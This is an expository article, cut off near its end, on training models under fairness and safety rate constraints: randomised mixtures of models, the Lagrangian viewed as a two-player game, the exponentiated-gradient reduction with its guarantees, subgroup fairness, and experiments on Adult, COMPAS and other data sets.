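# Fairness and safety constraints on a randomised mixture of models: what is guaranteed, and what a convex surrogate costs

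## The problem: limits on expected outcomes, and why mixing models helps

Constrained learning means training a model to make few errors while also meeting stated requirements. Ordinary training only looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, where a loss is a number that measures how bad one answer is. A lender or a hospital usually has further obligations. The lender may have to accept men and women at similar rates, and a company with a chatbot may have to keep the average harm of its answers below some level. Statisticians have long used such limits. Neyman and Pearson, for example, capped the rate of one kind of error and minimised the other. Meeting these limits is harder with modern models, partly because many limits count yes-or-no decisions, which the usual training methods handle badly. The most accurate way to comply is often to keep several models and draw one at random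 for each decision.

### Limits written as averages

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, state the task in a general form. Choose the parameters θ to

minimise E₀(ℓ₀), subject to Eᵢ(ℓᵢ) ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

Here E₀(ℓ₀) is the expected loss. Each of the m limits has its own loss ℓᵢ, cap cᵢ and, where necessary, population, such as one group of applicants. A model is feasible if it meets every limit. Its violation of a limit is the amount by which it exceeds the cap.

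A cap on average harm is a limit of this kind. Let ℓᵢ be a harm score from 0 to 1 for each output, and let the cap be 0.02. Ninety-eight answers that score 0 and two that score 1 would just meet the cap. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) lists safety thresholds for language models among the existing uses of constrained training, along with fairness limits and caps on model size.

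Equal acceptance rates take one more step. Write h(X) = 1 if the model accepts an applicant with features X, and 0 if it refuses. The average of h(X) over a group is then the share of the group that the model accepts. Demographic parity is the requirement that this share be the same in every group A = a as in the population at large. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write it as a pair of linear inequalities on conditional averages for each group:

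E[h(X) | A = a] − E[h(X)] ≤ c

E[h(X)] − E[h(X) | A = a] ≤ c

With c = 0 the rates must match exactly, and a positive c lets them differ somewhat. With only two groups it is simpler to cap the difference between their rates, as the worked example below does. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" is a similar but looser condition, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's.

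A rate constraint is a limit on how often something happens. The term comes from Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. They show that such constraints can cover recall, accuracy on a subgroup, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one, and most of the usual fairness measures. Agarwal and colleagues point out that calibration does not fit their linear form, which requires groups that don't depend on the model. Calibration averages over people to whom the model gave a certain score (of those rated at 70% risk, 70% should default), so the group changes with the model. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes all group fairness measures as rate constraints.

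### Why a rate has no useful gradient

Most training works by gradient descent, which computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work on a rate, because a tiny change in the parameters almost always leaves the rate unchanged, so its gradient is zero.

A model with one parameter, a threshold t, accepts every applicant who scores at least t. If ten applicants have scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, the model accepts five of them at t = 0.50 and at t = 0.54, but four at t = 0.56. The acceptance rate is constant between scores and drops at each one, so its gradient is zero between scores and undefined at them. If the limit were 40%, raising the threshold slightly from 0.50 would meet it, but the gradient at 0.50 would not indicate this.

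The staircase is not convex either. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Convexity guarantees that a downhill search cannot get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest. Here the rate is 50% at t = 0.46 and 40% at t = 0.56, which average 45%, but halfway between them, at t = 0.51, it is 50%. For neural networks, even the ordinary smooth loss is not convex in the parameters.

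### What a mixture changes

A mixture is a probability distribution over models. For each decision the system draws one model, using probabilities called mixing weights, and follows that model's answer. If Q(h) is the weight on model h, then

error(Q) = Σ Q(h) × error(h),

and the same formula holds for every conditional average in the constraints. The derivation in Agarwal and colleagues takes a line or two. The draw has nothing to do with who the applicant is, so the chance of an error is the chance of drawing each model times that model's own error rate, added up. For the conditional averages the step relies on the condition from before, that membership of the group does not depend on the model.

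Mixing models makes the set of achievable outcomes convex. We can plot each available model as a dot, with its acceptance gap on one axis and its error on the other. The dots may form a ragged cloud or a curve with dents in it. A mixture of two models can sit anywhere on the straight line between their dots, so all the mixtures together fill the convex region inside a rubber band stretched round the cloud. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026), which extends the method to more than two classes, explains that the error and the fairness constraints are linear in the distribution over models, so a non-convex problem becomes a convex one. The problem is still non-convex in the parameters inside each model, but not in the mixing weights.

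Suppose a lender has two models and must keep the acceptance gap to 5 percentage points.

| | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 18% |
| A with probability ¼, B with probability ¾ | 42.5% | 37.5% | 5 points | 16% |

Model A is accurate but far over the limit. Model B meets the limit, so a lender restricted to one model would have to use B and accept 18% error. If the lender instead picks A at random a quarter of the time and uses B otherwise, the expected gap is exactly at the limit (¼ × 20 = 5) and the expected error falls to ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 18 = 16%.

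The formula applies to the mixture, not to a single model whose parameters are the mean of A's and B's. That model is a third dot on the plot, and may be a bad one. The formula averages signed gaps, so an equal mixture of a model that favours group 1 by 20 points and one that favours group 2 by 20 points has no gap.

### The Lagrangian, read as a game

The standard way to find a feasible and accurate solution is to fold the limits into the objective. Each constraint gets a non-negative weight λ, its multiplier, and the weighted sum is the Lagrangian. For the lender it is

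L = error + λ × (gap − 0.05),

which comes to 0.10 + 0.15λ for model A and 0.18 − 0.05λ for model B. One can read this as a game between two players. The learner picks the model and tries to make L small. The constraint player picks λ and tries to make L large, which it does by raising λ when the current model violates the limit and lowering λ when there is room to spare.

If the learner must play a single model, this game has no equilibrium. When λ is below 0.4, the learner does best with A, but A breaks the limit, so the constraint player raises λ. Above 0.4, the learner does best with B, whose gap is below the limit, so the constraint player lowers λ again. At λ = 0.4, A and B both give L = 0.16, but whichever the learner picks, the constraint player gains by changing λ. If the learner instead plays the mixture from the table, the gap is exactly 5 points, so the bracket is zero and the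 constraint player gains nothing by changing λ. At λ = 0.4 the learner cannot gain by switching either, since both models give L = 0.16. The mixture and λ = 0.4 are therefore an equilibrium, and its value of 0.16 is the mixture's 16% error.

Fixing λ does not help, though many practitioners use a fixed penalty. Every fixed λ other than 0.4 returns A or B. Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalties with a multiplier that changes during training. Their toy task had 400 synthetic points and required a linear classifier's average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, gave exactly 70%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a workable penalty.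 The task is also smooth, so the experiment is evidence about tuning but provides little evidence about rates.

The usual way to show that players who keep moving arrive at an equilibrium is through regret, which is how much worse a player did over all rounds than the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Suppose the constraint player sets λ to 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 over four rounds, and the learner replies with A, B, B and B. The constraint terms add up to 0.3 × 0.15 − 3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.03. With any constant λ they would have added up to zero against the same replies, so the regret is 0.03, or 0.0075 a round. Agarwal and colleagues build on the classical result that when both players' regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. For the learner, average play means the uniform mixture of iterates, which gives the model from each round the same probability.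 Here that means A once and B three times, which is the lender's mixture. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) still uses this argument, for problems with many classes.

Three more quantities turn up in nearly every guarantee.

The margin is the amount of slack that some available model has on every constraint (textbooks call the existence of a positive margin Slater's condition). Model B has a gap of 0 against a limit of 5 points, so the margin is 0.05. The margin matters because it limits how large the multipliers can get. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) prove in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* that at an equilibrium the multipliers sum to at most the range of the objective divided by the margin. For the lender, this bound is 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, while the true value is 0.4. A margin of 0.001 would raise the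 bound to 80, which would weaken the guarantees.

A surrogate constraint replaces a rate with a smooth or convex function. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), is a common smooth choice. If a model accepts every applicant whose score s is at least zero, an applicant with s = 0.2 counts as 1 in the real rate and as about 0.55 in the sigmoid version. The surrogate has a gradient but differs from the rate, and Cotter and colleagues warn that training on it can produce a model that is stricter than the real limit requires or one that fails to meet it.

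The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its value can change per unit change in its input. For the sigmoid it is ¼, so raising a score by 0.4 raises the output by at most 0.1. A yes-or-no decision has no such constant, because an arbitrarily small change in score can flip it from 0 to 1. Proofs need the constant to show that two models with nearly the same scores have nearly the same constraint values.

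### When no single model is an equilibrium

The lender's game has only two models, but *Two-Player Games* gives an example where the same thing happens with a continuum of models. The possible models are the points of a rectangle, and the loss is a surface above it that curves downwards everywhere, like part of a dome, so its lowest points are at corners. Three linear constraints limit the feasible models to a triangle inside the rectangle. Adding these constraints to the loss, with any multipliers, tilts the surface but cannot make it curve upwards, so the learner's best reply is always one of the four corners. All four lie outside the triangle, so each breaks at least one constraint, and the constraint player can always gain by raising a multiplier. Therefore, for any single model and any multipliers, at least one player can do better by changing.

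A randomised mixture can have a lower expected loss than the best feasible single model, even when every model in the mixture breaks a limit. Suppose the models form a triangle over which the constraint functions are linear and the loss is strictly concave. We can mix the corner models with weights that place their average position at the best feasible point in the triangle. Because the constraint functions are linear, their expected values under the mixture equal their values at that point, so the mixture satisfies the limits on average. Because the loss is strictly concave, the mixture's expected loss is lower than the loss at that point.

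Ramirez and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the goal is to minimise cos x over the interval from 0 to π/2 while keeping sin x ≤ ε. As x moves along the interval, the pair (cos x, sin x) traces a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. With ε = 0.5, the best single choice is x = π/6, where the objective is about 0.87. Minimising with a fixed penalty weight doesn't find this point. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the objective is at its maximum of 1. Choosing between these two endpoints with equal probability gives an average of 0.5 for both sin x and cos x. This meets the limit on average with a much lower objective than 0.87, because the averages lie on the chord between the endpoints, which is closer to the origin than the arc.

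The plain Lagrangian's missing equilibrium does not rule out training a single model successfully. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) studies a variant with an added quadratic penalty on violations. With a large enough penalty, the well-behaved local solutions of the constrained problem become points where training can settle. It also shows that a damped multiplier update, already popular because it reduces oscillation, amounts to the same method. On the cosine problem, the damped update found the right answer at every limit tested, while the undamped version oscillated or stopped at an endpoint. But the theory assumes twice-differentiable functions, which excludes raw rates, and the method finds only the best single model, which gives 0.87 rather than 0.5. It cannot solve the lender's problem, because no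 single model has a 5-point gap.

Mixtures, by contrast, have an equilibrium under very general conditions. The Lagrangian is linear in the mixing weights and linear in the multipliers. If both range over bounded convex sets, a classical theorem guarantees a choice of weights and multipliers from which neither player gains by changing its own choice. *Two-Player Games* proves that, with m constraints and continuous functions, a mixture of m + 1 models is enough. Rates are not continuous, so that theorem does not apply to them directly, but m + 1 models are also enough for the best weighting of any finite list of trained models, as with the lender, who had one binding limit and needed two models.

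Researchers have taken five approaches to getting a compliant model. Agarwal and colleagues keep the real constraint and randomise over models, using an ordinary weighted-classification routine as the learner. Others replace the constrained rate with a surrogate, often a hinge or a sigmoid, and return one model. *A Fletcher's Augmented Lagrangian-Based Stochastic First-Order Method for Nonconvex Equality-Constrained Optimization* (2026), for example, tests its algorithm on a sigmoid constraint on positive predictions for a minority group. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan use the surrogate only for the learner, which needs a gradient, and give the constraint player the real rate. Chamon and colleagues argue that a rich enough model makes the mixture unnecessary, up to an error that they can bound. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) starts from a fixed list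 of predictors and optimises only the mixing weights. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a surrogate loses, whether limits met in training still hold on new data, whether an average over models protects a person who gets only one draw from it, and how useful a limit on average harm is when the system is an agent or a language model.

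## Keep the constraint exact and randomise over models

A learner can meet a rate constraint without taking its gradient. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian assigns a penalty to refusing a sound applicant and a small extra penalty to accepting a member of a group whose acceptance rate is too high. Finding the model with the lowest total penalty is then an ordinary classification task with weighted examples, which standard software can handle. Agarwal and colleagues run this software many times, count how many people in each group the resulting model accepts, adjust the penalties according to the counts, and keep all the models as a mixture. The counts give the real rates, so the constraint stays exact. They call the method a reduction because it turns one constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones.

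Most earlier methods that built fairness into training worked for only one family of classifiers and replaced the constraint with a weaker one, such as a lack of correlation. Methods that correct a finished classifier work for any family, but they need each person's group when making a decision, and they may miss the most accurate fair classifier. The reduction also works for any family, and it needs group membership only during training. Its mixture is provably close in accuracy to the most accurate mixture within the limits.

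### Prices for single decisions

The software takes a cost of refusing, C⁰ᵢ, and a cost of accepting, C¹ᵢ, for each applicant i, and looks for the model with the lowest total cost. A package that takes only labels and weights also works if each applicant's label is the decision with the lower cost and the weight is the absolute difference between the two costs. The proofs assume an oracle, an idealised version of this software that, for any costs, finds a model in the family whose total cost is the lowest or within a stated error of the lowest.

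For demographic parity, the costs are

C⁰ᵢ = (1 if accepting i is correct, otherwise 0)

C¹ᵢ = (1 if refusing i is correct, otherwise 0) + λₐ/pₐ − Σλ

Here a is the applicant's group and pₐ is that group's share of the data. λₐ is the multiplier on "group a's rate is too high" minus the multiplier on "group a's rate is too low", so it can be negative. Σλ is the sum of these values over all groups. The formula divides by pₐ because one extra acceptance changes a small group's rate more than a large group's. It includes the last term because every acceptance also raises the overall rate, and the constraint compares each group's rate with the overall rate.

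Suppose the lender's two groups are of equal size. The equilibrium multiplier on the gap was 0.4, which in this notation is λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = −0.4. The penalty for accepting someone then rises by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in group 1 and falls by 0.8 in group 2.

| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of accepting | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 1 | 0.8 | accept | 0.2 |
| Group 1, would default | 0 | 1.8 | refuse | 1.8 |
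| Group 2, would repay | 1 | −0.8 | accept | 1.8 |
| Group 2, would default | 0 | 0.2 | refuse | 0.2 |

A classifier trained on these weights is penalised little for refusing a sound applicant from group 1 and heavily for refusing one from group 2. If the multiplier on the gap rose above 0.5, the surcharge would exceed 1 and change the labels as well as the weights. Sound applicants from group 1 would then be labelled as refusals, and future defaulters from group 2 as acceptances. The training software doesn't have to handle fairness explicitly, because it receives only labels and weights.

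### The training loop

The algorithm keeps a running tally zₖ for each constraint k, starting at zero, and repeats five steps.

1. Set each multiplier to λₖ = R × exp(zₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(zⱼ)). The constant R caps the total size of the multipliers. The 1 in the denominator leaves part of R unspent, and when the tallies are all very negative it leaves nearly all of it.
2. Turn the multipliers into costs and call the oracle once. One model is a sufficient reply, because at fixed multipliers no mixture has a lower Lagrangian than the best single model.
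3. Add the new model to the uniform mixture of iterates, and update the running average of the multipliers.
4. Work out how much each player could gain by deviating from these averages. The constraint player's best alternative is to set all multipliers to zero if the mixture is feasible, and otherwise to put all of R on the worst violation. The learner's best alternative takes another oracle call. Stop if neither gain exceeds a chosen accuracy ν.
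5. Otherwise, add η times the new model's violation of each constraint to that constraint's tally, where η is a step size and a constraint with room to spare counts as a negative violation.

The weights are computed from exponentials of the tallies, so each step multiplies a constraint's weight by a factor instead of adding to it. The method is named after this update, which is called exponentiated gradient.

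The lender's game can be run by hand. With one constraint, R = 1 and η = 2, the multiplier starts at 0.5. That is above 0.4, so the oracle returns model B. B is 5 points inside the limit, so the tally drops by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. After five rounds of B, the multiplier falls to 0.38 and the oracle returns model A, which breaks the limit by 15 points and raises the tally by 0.3. From then on, the models repeat in the order A, B, B, B. In the uniform mixture, A has 22% of the weight after 45 rounds and 24.7% after 405, approaching the ideal 25%. After 45 rounds, the test in step 4 gives 0.0023 as the most either player could still gain.

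### From a near-equilibrium to a nearly feasible mixture

A mixture from which neither player can gain much must nearly meet the constraints, but how nearly depends on the size of the multipliers. Cotter and colleagues prove the more informative version of this. Let Q be the mixture, λ̄ the averaged multipliers, and ‖λ̄‖ their sum. Suppose that the two players could gain at most ε between them:

max over λ of L(Q, λ) − min over h of L(h, λ̄) ≤ ε.

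Say Q breaks its worst constraint by v. The constraint player is using ‖λ̄‖ of its allowance R and has R − ‖λ̄‖ to spare. If it put all of the spare weight on the worst constraint, L would rise by (R − ‖λ̄‖) × v. No deviation gains more than ε, so

v ≤ ε / (R − ‖λ̄‖).

Setting the multipliers to zero instead gives a bound on the error. L(Q, 0) is just the error of Q. Let Q* be the most accurate feasible mixture. None of its constraint terms is positive, so L(Q*, λ̄) is at most the error of Q*. The inequality above keeps these two values of L within ε of each other, so

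error(Q) ≤ error(Q*) + ε.

The bound on v is worthless if ‖λ̄‖ is close to R, and this is where the margin comes in. Let h′ be a model with margin γ. Then L(h′, λ̄) ≤ error(h′) − γ‖λ̄‖. Comparing this with L(Q, 0) gives

‖λ̄‖ ≤ (ε + error(h′) − error(Q)) / γ ≤ (ε + range of the objective) / γ.

For the lender with ε = 0.01, the averaged multiplier is at most (0.01 + 0.08)/0.05 = 1.8. If R = 4, the mixture exceeds the limit by at most 0.01/(4 − 1.8) = 0.0045, or about half a percentage point.

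An imperfect oracle weakens both bounds. Cotter and colleagues show that if the oracle's model can be up to τ worse than the best one, then τ is added to ε, however many rounds the training runs. With τ = 0.02, the lender's ε becomes 0.03 and the bound on the violation rises to 1.7 points. No software guarantees a value of τ for this task, because finding the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple families. In practice the software minimises a smooth loss, so the oracle still uses a surrogate even though the constraint player counts real decisions.

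Agarwal and colleagues use a similar argument that needs no margin. They test the equilibrium with all of R on the worst constraint, which gives

R × v ≤ error(Q*) − error(Q) + 2ν ≤ 1 + 2ν,

and so v ≤ (1 + 2ν)/R. The 1 covers the extreme case in which breaking the limits takes the error from 100% to zero. This bound holds whenever some mixture is feasible, even if only barely, but it is usually much too pessimistic.

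### The theorems, with numbers

Theorem 1 in Agarwal and colleagues gives the number of rounds. After t rounds, the most that either player can gain is

νₜ ≤ R log(K + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²R,

where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the furthest that any model can be from a limit, on either side. The first term is the cost of starting with no idea which constraints matter, and it fades with time. The second comes from overshooting and shrinks only with the step size. In the proof, the learner's reply is already the best one in every round, so whatever gain remains is due to the constraint player's regret, for which a standard bound exists. With η = ν/(2ρ²R), the algorithm needs at most 4ρ²R² log(K + 1)/ν² rounds.

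Theorem 2 extends the result from the training data to the population. With high probability, the mixture's true error exceeds that of the best feasible mixture by at most 2ν plus a term that shrinks as n^−α, where n is the number of examples and α is ½ for most families of models, including linear ones and neural networks. The mixture violates each constraint by at most (1 + 2ν)/R, plus terms that are largest for the groups with the fewest examples. These bounds require the limits used in training to be slightly looser than the real ones, because otherwise a mixture that is fair on the population could fail on an unlucky sample.

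In Theorem 3, ν is proportional to n^−α and R to n^α, so that the optimisation error shrinks as fast as the sampling error. The number of rounds then grows as ρ²n^(4α) log K, which for α = ½ means it grows with the square of the number of examples. With 36,000 training examples, that is over a billion oracle calls, ignoring constant factors.

For demographic parity with two groups there are four constraints, and ρ is at most 2. With R = 10 and ν = 0.01, the bound on the number of rounds is

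16 × 10² × log 5 / 0.01² ≈ 26 million,

and the remaining slack is 1.02/10 = 0.102. After 26 million training runs, a group's acceptance rate could still be 10.2 points further from the overall rate than the limit allows, before any sampling error. Cutting that slack to one point would take R = 102 and about 2.7 billion rounds.

The margin-based bound can be far tighter at the same near-equilibrium. In Adult, a census data set often used in fairness research, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has no gap between groups and is wrong for the 24% who do. If the limit allows a 5-point deviation, this model has a margin of 0.05. Two players who can each gain at most 0.01 can gain at most 0.02 together, so ‖λ̄‖ is at most (0.02 + 0.24)/0.05 = 5.2, and with R = 10 the violation is at most 0.02/4.8, or 0.4 points. This advantage depends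 on a generous limit. If the limit allows only a 1-point deviation, the bound on ‖λ̄‖ rises to 26, which is more than R, and only the 10.2-point guarantee applies.

Neither argument reduces the 26 million rounds, but the stopping test does, because it measures the players' possible gains directly. In the lender's example, Theorem 1 allows a gain of 0.053 after 45 rounds, while the test measured 0.0023. Boubekraoui and colleagues, who build on the standard open-source implementation, report that a constrained logistic regression takes about ten seconds to train on a laptop, compared with two seconds without constraints. That is too short for millions of rounds. They set R to 20, and at that value the guarantee that needs no margin still leaves a slack of more than 5 points. A user who wants to know whether a particular mixture complies on the training data should therefore measure its rates,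 which is easy, rather than rely on the theorem.

### Tests on real data

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four data sets, training on a random 75% of each and testing on the rest. The protected attribute was gender in Adult and in the Dutch census, which was used to predict who has a prestigious occupation. It was race in the records of criminal defendants scored by the COMPAS risk tool, used to predict reoffending, and in those of law school students, used to predict who passes the bar exam. A further version of Adult combined gender and race into four groups. The underlying models were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees.

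The constraint was either demographic parity, which requires groups to have equal acceptance rates, or equalised odds, which requires equal rates among people with the same true label. Demographic parity has two known flaws that equalised odds avoids. It allows a classifier to be accurate for one group and guess at random for another, as long as the acceptance rates match, and it rules out even a perfect classifier if the share of positive labels differs between groups.

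They compared the reduction with unconstrained training and three other methods. Reweighting changes the weights of training examples to remove the association between group and label. Relabelling flips the labels of examples near the decision boundary and retrains the classifier. Post-processing adjusts a finished classifier's scores separately for each group. Because post-processing needs each person's group at decision time, they gave every method group membership as an input to keep the comparison fair.

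The reduction matched or beat the other methods on test data, up to statistical uncertainty. Some other method often beat relabelling on both error and fairness. Reweighting was efficient but often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing reduced disparities to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had higher error than the reduction at the same disparity. Nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, with the Dutch census as the main exception. These results are good evidence that the reduction works, but on most of the data sets the choice of method made little difference to accuracy.

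Agarwal and colleagues also tried a version that returns a single model. It runs the oracle over a grid of multipliers and keeps the model with the best trade-off. On the training data it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities, as expected from the lender's example, where no single model has a 5-point gap. But on test data its results were very close to the mixture's, which weakens the case for randomising, at least with two groups and one definition of fairness. The grid soon becomes too large as groups are added, since four groups already need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

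Boubekraoui and colleagues later ran the original method on three data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, using logistic regression and ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives their averages for unconstrained training and for training under demographic parity. The last column gives the larger of two gaps between groups in the rate of correct predictions, one among people whose true label is yes and the other among people whose true label is no.

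| Data set | Acceptance gap | Accuracy | Gap in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18.5 → 1.8 points | 83.6% → 81.7% | 14.0 → 26.9 points |
| COMPAS | 17.4 → 4.1 points | 67.5% → 66.5% | 10.2 → 6.1 points |
| German credit | 21.2 → 10.9 points | 75.2% → 74.2% | 18.1 → 10.6 points |

On Adult, the method cut the acceptance gap by nine-tenths and lowered accuracy by two points. German credit has only 1,000 records, and its remaining gap varied a lot between test folds. The last column for Adult shows the limits of an exact constraint, because the method met the required equality but nearly doubled a different inequality. Training for equalised odds instead cut the gap in correct predictions on Adult to 4.2 points, but left an acceptance gap of 9.5 points.

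### Very many subgroups

A mixture can meet every listed constraint and still treat an unlisted group very badly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an example with a population split evenly by race and gender. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

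The obvious remedy, adding constraints for each combination of attributes, requires a lot of computation in each round. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups, with two constraints each. The algorithm in Agarwal and colleagues keeps a tally for every constraint, so each round would have to compute about a million acceptance rates. The number of rounds is less of a problem, because K enters Theorem 1 only through a logarithm, and going from two groups to a million multiplies the bound on rounds by about nine.

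Kearns and colleagues describe the subgroups by a family of simple rules on the protected attributes, such as a weighted sum above a threshold. The family has to be limited in some way, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. For each subgroup g they require

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ.

For false positives, α(g) is the share of the population that belongs to g and has a negative true label, and β(g) is the difference between the group's false-positive rate and the overall one. Here γ is the permitted unfairness, not the margin. With acceptance rates in place of false positives, the product α(g)β(g) for black women in the example is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Using the product makes the condition practical to check on a finite sample, but it protects small groups only weakly. At γ = 0.005, a group that makes up 1% of the population could have a rate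 50 percentage points from the overall rate.

The constraint player now has to search the whole family for the subgroup that fares worst. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a classifier that accepts half the population has a subgroup with unfairness γ, then membership in that subgroup, or its complement, predicts the decisions with at least 50% + γ accuracy. In the example, guessing "refused" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, a rule in the family that is right 50% + γ of the time identifies a group with unfairness of at least γ/2.

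This equivalence means that merely checking a finished classifier for unfair subgroups is hard in the worst case, because under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can always solve such prediction problems, even for simple combinations of attributes. In practice, however, any learning method that works well on a given data set can also be used to audit classifiers on it.

Their algorithm swaps the players' roles. In each round, the constraint player makes the best reply by finding the worst subgroup and putting its whole allowance R on it, so it never needs a full list of tallies. The learner must now keep its regret low. It adds up the losses so far, adds random noise, and calls the oracle to find the best model, a technique called Follow the Perturbed Leader. With oracles for both models and subgroups, the algorithm produces, in polynomial time, a mixture whose error is within ν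 of the best fair one and whose unfairness exceeds γ by at most a constant times ν. The step from equilibrium to feasibility leaves the same slack as before, (1 + 2ν)/R.

Kearns and colleagues used a simpler procedure in their experiment, called fictitious play, in which each player makes its best reply to the uniform mixture of everything the other has played so far. This procedure is proven to converge in the limit, but has not been proven to do so in polynomial time. The task was to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. The models used all 122 features, and the subgroups were defined by thresholds on weighted sums of 18 of them, mostly racial statistics. Ordinary linear regression served as both oracles.

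With R = 10, most runs levelled off by 6,000 rounds and had roughly converged by 8,000. The settings in the proof would require about 6.6 million rounds on this data at ν = 0.1 and 95% confidence, each with many oracle calls. The mixtures from these runs ranged from 21% error with no detected unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given 30% error. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean, for example, that a subgroup of low-crime communities, making up a quarter of all communities, has a false-positive rate 10 percentage points above or below the average.

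The theorem does not explain the impressive convergence, because at R = 10 the guaranteed slack is at least 0.1, while the limits in the experiment were all below 0.03. The evidence of fairness is that a regression used to search for unfair subgroups found none, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst one. All the results are also on the training data. They show that the game can converge with a very large family of subgroups, which had been in doubt, but not that the 21% mixture is free of unfair subgroups.

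### More than two outcomes

The original method handles yes-or-no decisions. Agarwal and colleagues note that it can enforce several definitions of fairness together, but they imposed only one at a time in their experiments. Boubekraoui and colleagues extend the method to several classes and test demographic parity and equalised odds together as well as separately. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of receiving each label, so nobody has to say which label is favourable. With two groups and c classes, this takes 4c constraints, and equalised odds takes 4c². With five classes, the totals are 20 and 100, which are easily manageable because the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints.

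Each training example now has a weight for every class. The algorithm relabels the example with the highest-weighted class, uses the largest absolute weight as the example's importance, and trains an ordinary classifier. Their theorem has the familiar form, in which the players' possible gains after T rounds scale as R√log(K + 1)/√T, plus the oracle's error τ. But with more than two classes the relabelling step is an approximation, because it penalises every wrong answer equally, whereas the Lagrangian weights each class differently. Any resulting loss is included in τ, and the theorem does not quantify it.

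They tested the method on seven data sets with three or more classes. With logistic regression and the demographic-parity constraint, the largest gap between groups for any class changed as follows.

| Data set | Largest gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 11.7 → 7.5 points | 60.6% → 60.9% |
| Crime | 38.2 → 19.3 points | 47.4% → 34.3% |
| Drug use | 21.3 → 8.2 points | 68.7% → 68.2% |
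| Law school | 8.3 → 1.8 points | 66.6% → 67.3% |
| Obesity | 5.0 → 5.0 points | 66.8% → 68.7% |
| Parkinson's disease | 21.4 → 5.3 points | 47.3% → 48.0% |
| Wine quality | 11.5 → 5.7 points | 45.4% → 45.9% |

On five of the seven, the gap shrank and accuracy hardly moved. The clear failure was crime, where the gap only halved and accuracy fell by 13 points. Crime and obesity have the most classes, and their results were also the most sensitive to the algorithm's settings. That fits the worry about relabelling, though the experiments do not isolate the cause. The version trained for equalised odds did better on crime, with 44.7% accuracy, but left a gap of 29.6 points.

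Imposing both definitions at once on Adult produced an acceptance gap of 7.7 points and a gap in correct predictions of 11.9 points, with 82.9% accuracy. Both gaps are smaller than without constraints, but each is larger than when the method targets that definition alone.

The results also depended on the underlying model. With logistic regression or boosted trees, the extended method generally did better than DEMV, an earlier technique from two of the same researchers that rebalances the training data and then trains as usual. DEMV did better with random forests. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that a random forest's response to small changes in the example weights is mostly noise, which would make it a poor oracle.

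## Replace the constraint with a convex surrogate and return one model

With a convex surrogate, the learner minimises a convex loss over the parameters of a single model, subject to convex constraints. Standard software can solve the lender's problem in this form to any chosen accuracy. The resulting model gives the same application the same answer every time, so an auditor can reproduce any decision.

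This approach also needs no oracle, so its guarantee covers the computation that actually runs. However, the guarantee applies to the surrogate, and extends to the real rate only if the surrogate has the right shape.

### What replaces the yes-or-no decision

Let s be a model's score for a case, and suppose the model accepts the case when s ≥ 0. Each method below replaces the indicator, which is 1 if s ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, with a function of s that has a useful gradient.

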